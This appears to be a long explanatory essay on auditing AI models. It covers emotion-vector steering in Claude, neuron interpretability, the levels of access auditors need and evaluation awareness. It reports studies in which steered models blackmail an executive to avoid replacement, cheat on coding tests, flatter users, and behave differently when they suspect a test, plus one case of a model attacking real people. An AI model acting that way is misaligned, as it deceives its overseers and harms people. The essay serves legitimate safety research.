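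The researchers conclude that the model has *functional emotions*, meaning that it expresses itself and behaves somewhat like a person influenced by an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts produce this behaviour. They stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also interprets the evidence as being about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

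### Building a vector from stories

Sofroniew and colleagues first needed text whose emotion they knew. They had Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that the intended emotion came across.

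They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They subtracted the average across all emotions from the average for each emotion, as Lindsey did for "bread".

Stories about calm characters might still differ from the rest in some irrelevant way, for instance by having longer sentences. To reduce such confounds, the researchers recorded the model's activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions along which these varied most. They kept enough directions to account for half the variation. For each direction u, scaled to length 1, they removed the part of the emotion vector v that lay along it:

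cleaned v = v − (v · u)u

If v is (3, 4) and the neutral dialogues vary mostly in the first number, then u is (1, 0) and the cleaned vector is (0, 4). The researchers say the vectors probably still contain some confounds, though their main findings also held without the cleaning step.

### Does a vector respond to meaning or to vocabulary?

In a large collection of other documents, each vector's readings were highest on passages that illustrated its emotion. As with Chen and colleagues' probes, the wording of the passages alone might explain this.

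Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well a story's vocabulary alone identifies its emotion. Another researcher had generated the stories, which covered 12 emotions, by giving Anthropic's prompt to a different model. Barenholtz represented each word as a static vector, a list of numbers that records which other words it tends to appear with. A word's vector stays the same in every context. Barenholtz then averaged the vectors of all the words in each story, ignoring their order. These averages identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of new stories, compared with about 8% for guessing. Banning the word "desperate" does not remove the words that usually surround it, such as those about arrest, unemployment and a broken marriage.

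In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the vector-building on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B without chatbot training. In both Claude and Gemma, the emotion vectors varied most along a direction running roughly from unpleasant to pleasant. Its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was 0.81 in Claude and 0.72 in Gemma. However, the correlation was already 0.48 in the fixed numbers that Gemma assigns to each token before it processes any context.

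Hollowell also found that at least 52% of the vectors gave their highest reading on a token that expresses no concept of its own. A display that highlights the most "desperate" word in a transcript could therefore highlight an irrelevant word, even in the right passage.

Sofroniew and colleagues had expected simple word-based methods to find a similar arrangement of emotions, so their better evidence that the vectors respond to meaning comes from prompts in which only a number changes. In one, a user mentions taking a dose of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, for back pain, and the number of milligrams varies. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that as the dose became life-threatening, the "afraid" reading just before the reply rose and the "calm" reading fell.

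In another version, the user reports feeling great and having no pain, and asks for help getting more of the drug. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made no clear difference in the model's early layers but raised the "terrified" reading in later ones. The model had apparently combined the number with the rest of the message. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors cannot test this result and expects prompts like these, along with steering, to give the best evidence about the model itself.

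### Whose emotion is it?

The user in that example is delighted, but the "terrified" reading rises during the user's message. The reading reflects how the model has assessed the situation, so a dashboard that displayed it as the user's mood would be wrong.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant at that point in the text, especially for predicting the next words. While Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the characters' emotions, and afterward they may return to the assistant's. In eight conversations where the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would express, readings during the reply correlated more strongly with readings just before it (0.87) than with readings at the end of the user's message (0.59).

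The researchers also looked for a lasting mood. They trained a probe on the model's internal activations during dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something unrelated. The probe identified the right emotion from 15 options 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings contained little recognisable emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. The model might still store a lasting mood in a form that this kind of probe misses, or it might look back at earlier text whenever the emotion becomes relevant.

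To separate the speakers in a conversation, the researchers generated dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. They built separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns and found that the model used two kinds of representation.

| | During the human's turn | During the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
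| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

For a given emotion, the two "present speaker" vectors were very similar, and so were the two "other speaker" vectors. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors were nearly perpendicular, so a probe for one would detect almost nothing of the other. The pattern was the same when the researchers called the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model seems to represent the user's emotion the same way it represents any other speaker's.

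This makes it easier to inspect what the model has inferred about its user, as long as the auditor chooses the right probe. The vectors built from stories resemble the present-speaker vectors, so an auditor who used them while the model was writing its reply would mostly measure the emotion of the reply. The auditor would need the other-speaker vectors to look for the user's emotion.

Even those vectors may not isolate the user's mood, because they also seem to contain something about how the present speaker might react to it. The researchers built them from fictional speakers with assigned emotions, and Holmov and colleagues' probes for user traits did much worse once the conversations no longer contained planted cues, so the vectors would need testing on real users.

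### Steering toward bliss and hostility

The researchers also steered the model to test whether it uses these emotion concepts. They described 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair in both orders, making 4,032 comparisons. They then used the choices to rate each activity with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities with a higher "blissful" reading tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those with a higher "hostile" reading lower (−0.74).

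Next, the researchers added one emotion vector at a time while the model read the descriptions of half the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of choosing an activity that is d points ahead of another is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, a gain of 212 points for one would therefore raise its chance of being chosen from 50% to 77%, and a loss of 303 points would lower it to 15%.

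The researchers tested 35 vectors in this way. Vectors whose readings had gone with higher scores before steering generally raised scores when added, and those with a stronger association generally had a larger effect (a correlation of 0.85). This is better evidence than the two extreme cases because it connects the effects of steering to a pattern that exists without steering. It still doesn't show exactly what steering changed. The researchers added each vector while the model was reading about an activity, so the model may have represented the activity as more pleasant without any change in its preferences.

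### Flattery, blackmail and cheating

Steering also changed the model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter a user who was wrong. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector increased sycophancy. Subtracting these vectors reduced it but made the replies harsher.

In one test, a user claimed their paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and unreliable memory as explanations. When steered toward "loving", it encouraged the user to paint hopeful scenes instead of fearing their "gift". When steered away from "calm", it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

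For the blackmail test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that another AI system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version showed so much *evaluation awareness* (recognition that it is being tested) that it never blackmailed anyone in this scenario.

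The researchers also gave the model coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a program that added up a list of numbers faster than was realistically possible. It could pass by exploiting the even spacing of the numbers in the test lists. One program checked only ten entries and then used a formula, so it would give a wrong total for a list whose spacing became irregular later.

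| Steering, at strength 0.05 | Blackmail in one scenario | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |

At a strength of 0.05, the added vector was 5% as long as the model's typical activation vector at that layer. Across seven coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the "desperate" vector was subtracted at strength 0.1, and about 70% of the time when it was added at the same strength.

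When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model's reasoning on the list task included outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they added "desperate", the model cheated just as often, but an example transcript showed no clear sign of emotion. A monitor that looked for agitated language would have missed the cheating in that transcript. A careful reader could still have caught it, because the model wrote out its plan to use the formula, but would not have learned from the text that a representation of desperation had made the cheating more likely.

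Adding either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate, so the effect did not depend simply on whether an emotion was positive or negative. Subtracting "nervous" raised the rate, and the model then expressed few moral reservations. Adding "angry" raised the rate at lower strengths. At high strength it lowered the rate, but only because the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten with.

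Steering can also put a model into states that would never arise in ordinary use. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that emotion steering made one small model produce Chinese text and another produce emoji. In Ferrara's button experiment, even steering in random directions made Qwen delete the photographs about a fifth of the time. In Anthropic's results, "calm" and "desperate" had opposite effects, which is some evidence that disruption alone does not explain them.

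Readings without steering give some evidence that the "desperate" state arises naturally. In the blackmail test, the readings were higher for the versions of the prompt that led to more blackmail. In the list task, they rose as the model's attempts failed and dropped after the cheating program passed. They also rose in an internal coding session when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. But natural readings rise and fall, whereas the researchers steered throughout the blackmail test, so the 72% blackmail rate does not measure how much blackmail naturally occurring desperation would cause.

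Anthropic suggests monitoring these vectors in deployed models, so that a spike in "desperate" or "panicked" could trigger closer checks. Such a monitor would have to distinguish the model's own state from the emotions of people it is reading about. In the blackmail transcript, the "desperate" reading first jumped when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair secret. A user who writes about an eviction could trigger the same checks.

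Reading the vectors can also show what a developer's training has changed. In one prompt, a user says they have stopped talking to most people because only the chatbot really listens. Chatbot training raised the "weary" and "gloomy" readings just before the reply and lowered the "elated" reading. The trained model also expressed concern about the user's isolation more directly.

### Can auditors read the neurons themselves?

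The 171 vectors can detect only the concepts on the researchers' list, which includes "lonely" and "vulnerable" but not "easily persuaded" or "likely to pay more". An auditor who doesn't know what to look for would prefer to start from the network's own parts instead of from a list.

The most obvious parts of a model to examine are its *neurons*. When a neuron in a language model is active, it adds its own fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how active it is. Most researchers gave up on interpreting neurons one by one because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network uses combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons. *The Story So Far* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Someone looking only at neuron 1 would see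 it respond to both cats and chairs.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to promote this explanation, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mostly wrong. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shapes, which both contain. Other neurons seem to acquire related meanings as they develop. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

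In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Each neuron has two poles because its positive and negative activations can have different meanings. GPT-2 XL, an older model, allows a closer comparison with earlier work. Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons in 2023, but now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* against treating 1.7% and 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

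Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Almost any set of inputs can seem to share a concept if the description is broad enough. A stricter test is whether the description predicts when the neuron will be active. In Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are predictable and can also be described concisely.

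Researchers at Anthropic partly avoided this problem by also examining what a neuron adds to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, though a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

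Neurons also compare well with a popular alternative, sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split activations into separate features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as these features do, so an auditor would have about as few parts to examine.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested practical uses of neurons. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of modified models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the modification had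 introduced. Such a comparison could expose a change that nobody had thought to build a probe for, but the auditor needs both versions of the model.

An auditor who understands most of a model's neurons may still miss a particular representation of the user. Nanda points out that it is hard to guarantee a complete understanding, because a neuron with a harmless description could contribute to a harmful plan in combination with another. A model's estimate that a user is easy to persuade might similarly be spread across neurons for politeness, hesitation and late-night messages, and an auditor reading their descriptions one at a time would find none of them suspicious.

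## How much access does an auditor need?

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the emotion experiments on Claude, because adding a vector to a model's activations requires access that the company's customers don't have. For the same reason, Singh and colleagues could not directly replicate Lindsey's injected-thought experiment and had to use open models instead.

Results from other models can't show what is true of Claude. For example, only Anthropic can find out whether Claude shares Qwen's tendency to agree with strange claims during an injection. Outsiders can read and criticise Lindsey's method, but they can't try a different control question on the same model.

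### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. *Black-box access* lets an auditor only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. *Grey-box access* adds limited internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token. *White-box access* lets an auditor examine or alter the weights and activations. *Outside-the-box access* lets an auditor see training data, code, documents, logs and internal test results.

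| Access | What an auditor can do | Example: does a chatbot infer its users' age? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Run test questions and search for inputs that cause failures | Ask the same question from accounts with different hints about age |
| Grey-box | Also use the probabilities to guide the search | Notice that a hint makes some advice more likely, even if the reply stays the same |
| White-box | Also probe, steer and retrain the model | Train an age probe, then steer along its direction |
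| Outside-the-box | Trace problems to data and design decisions, and see what the developer already found | Learn that a separate age classifier exists and how often it is wrong |

Outside-the-box access does not include the other three kinds. An auditor could read every document about a chatbot without having permission to send it a message.

Auditors can also learn things from documents that they cannot learn from queries. Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box auditor sees the combined result of a model and any filters around it, so the auditor cannot study them separately. When Common Sense Media's testers told ChatGPT they were 13, they could tell that the chatbot and the age classifier disagreed only because the settings page displays the classifier's result.

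Retraining a model on a small number of examples, known as *fine-tuning*, can reveal abilities that its developer tried to remove. A black-box auditor might conclude that such an ability is gone when the model has only learned not to show it.

### Why passing every test does not rule out a hidden trigger

Suppose one chatbot never manipulates anyone, and a second is identical except that it manipulates users who write one particular sentence. An auditor who never sends that sentence gets the same transcripts from both and cannot use them to tell the chatbots apart. Casper and colleagues make the general point that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

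An auditor cannot try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token messages. An auditor who sent a billion a second for a billion years would cover less than one in 10^21 of them.

Auditors can still estimate how common a behaviour is if they assume that their tests resemble real use. Say an auditor draws n conversations at random from real use and finds no manipulation. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

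p ≈ 3 / n

If an audit finds no problems in 3,000 conversations, problems could still occur in one conversation in 1,000. For a service with 100 million conversations a week, that rate would mean 100,000 affected conversations a week. A trigger that occurs once in a million conversations would have only a 0.3% chance of appearing in the audit.

An auditor with the weights has the whole system but still cannot test every input. The weights do allow a better search, because the auditor can calculate which change to an input would push the output furthest in a given direction instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues add that some failures are easier to find by disturbing the activations directly than by looking for the text that would cause them. As with all steering, though, the disturbance may produce a state that no real message would.

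They also argue that understanding a model's computation can provide evidence that a failure does not exist, which examples alone cannot do. They give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any collection of good replies.

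This test would rarely give such a clear result. A model that processes the sentence "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly have some trace of it in its activations, whether or not the trace affects its advice. Even when users say nothing about themselves, their wording may give a probe enough information to classify them, as Garg found with Chen and colleagues' conversations. An auditor will more likely find the information and then have to test, by steering or similar methods, whether the model uses it.

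### Searching models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test how much access helps by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether an auditor finds it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) write in *AuditBench* that earlier work of this kind supplied only a handful of models, too few for general conclusions about auditing methods. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, deferring to them when they are wrong or favouring one country. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

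The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an investigation as a success if any of the ten was right, which is generous, because a real auditor would still have to find out which one was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, then had the examined model continue them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools helped with some models but not with others. One of them, steering toward honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

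This is evidence against assuming that more access always produces a better audit, but the result depends on the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that revealed useful evidence on their own often did not help the auditor, because it used them too little, could not tell useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A more capable auditor might do better with the same evidence. The winning tool is described as "black-box", but it needs more access than a customer has through an ordinary chat window.

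The choice of tests also mattered. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the auditor transcripts from 106 standard scenarios, its successes on models that deferred to users rose from 17 of 64 investigations with chat alone to 41. On models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 of 64 to 37.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box audits of models with planted biases succeeded mostly where the model's reasoning stated the bias openly (a correlation of 0.79). Such audits may therefore miss hidden inferences about users, because a model can make those without writing them down.

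### When the model recognises its examiner

The 3/n estimate also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. That assumption can be false if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. An auditor who questions a chatbot is one of its users, and the chatbot may infer that this user is an auditor much as it infers that another user is elderly.

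Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that six open models infer whether they are being evaluated. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then applied the probe to real chats and to questions from a published honesty test. At the best layer in each model, the probe ranked a randomly chosen real chat as more like real use than a randomly chosen test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Real chats and test questions also differ in subject and style, so the probe may partly have detected those differences.

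At least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The probe's reading barely predicted which replies did show awareness, though there were few such replies to predict. An auditor who relied on the text would have concluded that these models did not distinguish tests from real use.

The strongest models mention far more often than other models that they might be in a test. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. 凤凰网 reports the figure from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being evaluated, and a cautious model might consider the possibility in ordinary work too.

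Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Its standard is stricter, because investigators with access to the model's internals count a transcript only if a representation of being in a test seems to connect to a concrete choice the model makes. cheema objects that Anthropic's safety report gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

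A short calculation shows why that matters. Let p be the share of test cases in which a model suspects a test, and q the share of real cases in which it does. Let a be its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects a test, and b its rate when it doesn't. Then

rate in tests = p × a + (1 − p) × b
rate in real use = q × a + (1 − q) × b

and the real rate exceeds the test rate by (p − q)(b − a). Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of test cases and 10% of real ones, and misbehaves 1% of the time when suspicious and 5% when not. The tests will show misbehaviour in 1.8% of cases, while the real rate is 4.6%. If suspicion were equally common in both settings, or had no effect on behaviour, the tests would be accurate however high p was.

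If a model says in 96% of test runs that it might be in a test, an auditor has few other runs to learn from. Out of 1,000 runs, about 40 would remain. Even if the model never misbehaved in those 40, its rate of misbehaviour in such cases could still be about 7%. It might also have suspected a test in some of them without saying so.

### Awareness can make a model look worse

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that models behaved worse when they were more likely to suspect a test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding sessions. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

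The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. This is presumably because a model that thinks a warning is a trick has a reason to ignore it. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

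An auditor therefore cannot correct for awareness by assuming that every result is too favourable. The ranking of models may be more reliable than the rates. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, in the same study, models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use.

According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, an outside company that tests models for deception, declined to draw conclusions about the alignment of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo saw so much awareness of being tested that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

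Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating a model's bad behaviour as important evidence even when its reasoning mentions a simulation. Their paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examines a July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during an AISI security test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When they re-created the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

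### More realistic tests and other evidence

One of developers' two main replies to the problem is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI takes conversations from real use, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point. For coding tasks, another model imitates the software tools' responses. Anthropic builds scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

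However, OpenAI warns that a test setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. It also warns that models can recognise even a test based on a real conversation if the simulated tools respond inconsistently. Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can currently detect.

The second reply is to rely on several kinds of evidence. OpenAI combines fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI auditors that search for failures. Anthropic bases some of its arguments on evidence that does not depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models after release.

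Several methods are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three methods would each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. If they all fail for the same reason, such as the model detecting that it is being checked, all three will miss it 10% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that models may understand their monitoring better than researchers believe, so tests and monitoring could fail together.

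Evidence from a model's internals is probably the most independent kind, because it does not depend on the model's output mentioning a suspected test. An auditor with white-box access could also weaken the model's internal representation of being in a test and see whether its behaviour changes, which would estimate the difference between a and b. An outside auditor with only black-box access cannot inspect or alter the internals, and has no record of how the model behaves in real use.

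### Matching the access to the claim

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that developers should be able to make about models that might work against them. One is that training never rewarded such behaviour, and another is that no model attempted it while the company was using it internally. An auditor can't check either claim just by questioning the finished model, and would need training records for the first and logs of the internal use for the second.

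The same approach works for systems that model their users. Proving a claim false often takes less access than supporting it.

| Claim | Least access that could prove it false | Least access that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| A model's self-report is accurate | Black-box, if the report is about visible conduct; white-box, if it is about an internal state | The same, plus logs for conduct that the auditor did not see |
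| A chatbot does not infer a given trait of its users | Black-box, using accounts that differ in one cue | White-box, though a failed probe leaves some doubt |
| An emotion reading is correct | Black-box, plus people's own accounts of how they felt | The same, plus logs if the emotion is rare |
| A product does not shift opinions | Black-box, plus a randomised experiment on users | The same for large effects; the company's cooperation for small ones |
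| The audited model is the one in use | Black-box, if their answers differ by more than chance | White-box and outside-the-box, covering the system that is running |

More access to a model does little to help an auditor check whether it reads emotions correctly or changes users' opinions, because the missing evidence is about people. Autischer and colleagues had full access to their emotion classifier and still did not know how the people in the photographs had felt. Likewise, an auditor who understood every neuron in a persuasive chatbot might still not know how many users had changed their minds.

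Black-box queries cannot establish that the audited model is the one in use, or rule out a hidden trigger, because two models may agree on every question the auditor asks and differ on another. An auditor with deeper access can compare *hashes*, short fingerprints calculated from a file that would almost certainly change if anybody altered a single weight. But matching weights are not enough, because a system prompt, a filter or stored memories can change what the same model does. A system can also change while researchers are measuring it, as Facebook's feed did when Meta made emergency changes during the 2020 election study.

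### The case for less access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, and leaves open when they need more. Black-box tests reveal less confidential information, and auditors can use the same test on systems that work completely differently. The paper also describes the results as guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice. Evaluation awareness undermines that guarantee. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, the test results were off by at least ten percentage points for every model.

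Security is a more serious objection to white-box access. A leak could give competitors a company's trade secrets, or let criminals use a powerful model without its safeguards. But the company can run an auditor's white-box tests on its own servers and return the results, so the auditor never holds a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. Some combinations of results could still let someone reconstruct the weights, so they suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone else decide. They also point out that companies already trust employees with such secrets, and that competitors regularly try to hire those employees.

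Companies have also argued that auditors don't need deeper access. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's argument is plausible for some claims in the table, since an auditor couldn't tell from source code whether a face reader had correctly identified fear. But input and output tests alone can't support the claim that a chatbot has inferred nothing about its user.

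Privacy is the best reason to limit access, but that reason applies mainly to logs of users' conversations. An auditor who reads a model's activations while it processes invented conversations learns nothing about any real user. By contrast, to check OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress, clinicians would have to read private conversations, including many that the company's classifier had not flagged. Removing names would not always hide the identity of someone who had described their illness, job and family.

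## How can auditors get confidential access and still be independent?

The company being audited holds most of the evidence an auditor needs. It usually also chooses the auditor, decides how much to show it, and can often stop it from publishing. In 2020, for example, HireVue picked the use case that ORCAA examined, and people had to sign a legal agreement to read the report. An auditor who works entirely from outside avoids these restrictions but has only black-box access, which cannot support many claims about what a system infers.

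### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that companies with the most capable models give outside auditors deep access to non-public information, and that the auditors publish conclusions others can rely on. An audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. A chatbot that exploits what it infers about its users could cause this last kind of harm, which companies' own safety policies only partly cover.

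Auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one chatbot can still mislead. The company may run a riskier version for another customer, or relax a filter a week after the audit.

Brundage and colleagues define four *AI Assurance Levels*, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time | Access | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
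|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, including its reasoning; some documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Some internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
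| 3 (high) | Years | Weights and activations of all models; training data; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; unannounced inspections; tamper-evident logs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

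Suppose a company says its companion chatbot does not use signs of loneliness to keep people talking. At level 1, auditors would test the chatbot and largely rely on the company's account of how it was trained. At level 2, they could repeat some of the company's own tests and read samples of its training logs. At level 3, they could look inside the chatbot for a representation of loneliness, strengthen or weaken it to see how the chatbot's behavior changes, and check what training had rewarded. Level 4 is meant to catch a company that gives auditors full access to one version of the chatbot while hiding another.

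Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible but could be in 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. Auditors get full white-box access only at level 3, so a level 2 audit might not support a claim that a chatbot infers nothing about a given trait. However, a company could give auditors white-box access to one model without first meeting level 3's other requirements, such as years of monitoring across the company.

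Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits.

### What companies offer

AI developers describe a narrower role for outsiders. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry association Frontier Model Forum, outside assessors can check a developer's tests, apply their own methods or supply missing expertise. Their work complements but does not replace internal safety processes, and developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors. By contrast, under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, auditors could define their own criteria and change the audit's scope as problems emerged.

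OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company gives assessors access to models with fewer safeguards, or to the models' chain of thought, when a test requires it. The contract excerpts published with it require assessors to get written approval before publishing research from this work, and they classify the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

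OpenAI also describes a case where more access would not have helped much. It wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make its open-weight model gpt-oss by retraining it. Few outside groups had the infrastructure to repeat the experiments, so assessors reviewed OpenAI's methods and results instead. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

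OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports state exactly which claim and system the evaluators tested, how much computation they allowed, and how they checked for cheating and evaluation awareness. Such reports would be much easier to judge, but the playbook doesn't discuss who should choose the evaluators or who can block their findings.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) addresses companies' worries about security. It was written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google and input from 39 experts. The paper rates six types of access, from ordinary queries to computing infrastructure, against seven security risks, such as model theft, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work ends. It assigns each safeguard to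 the developer, the evaluator or both. Because each type of access is rated separately, a company that worries about one type has less excuse to refuse an entire audit.

### Examining a model without taking a copy

The simplest way to protect a model during an audit is to have the auditor work under supervision at the company's offices, use the company's computers, and take away only notes that the company has checked. Companies considering a merger use similar "clean rooms" to examine each other's secrets. An auditor on site can see raw evidence and follow up an odd result at once, but has to trust that the files are genuine and complete. The company may also see which tests the auditor runs and train its next model to pass them.

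With remote queries, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, the auditor sends instructions such as "train a probe for age on these conversations", and the company returns only the results. Results that are too detailed would give the weights away, because many steps in a neural network multiply a list of activations x by a matrix of weights W:

y = Wx

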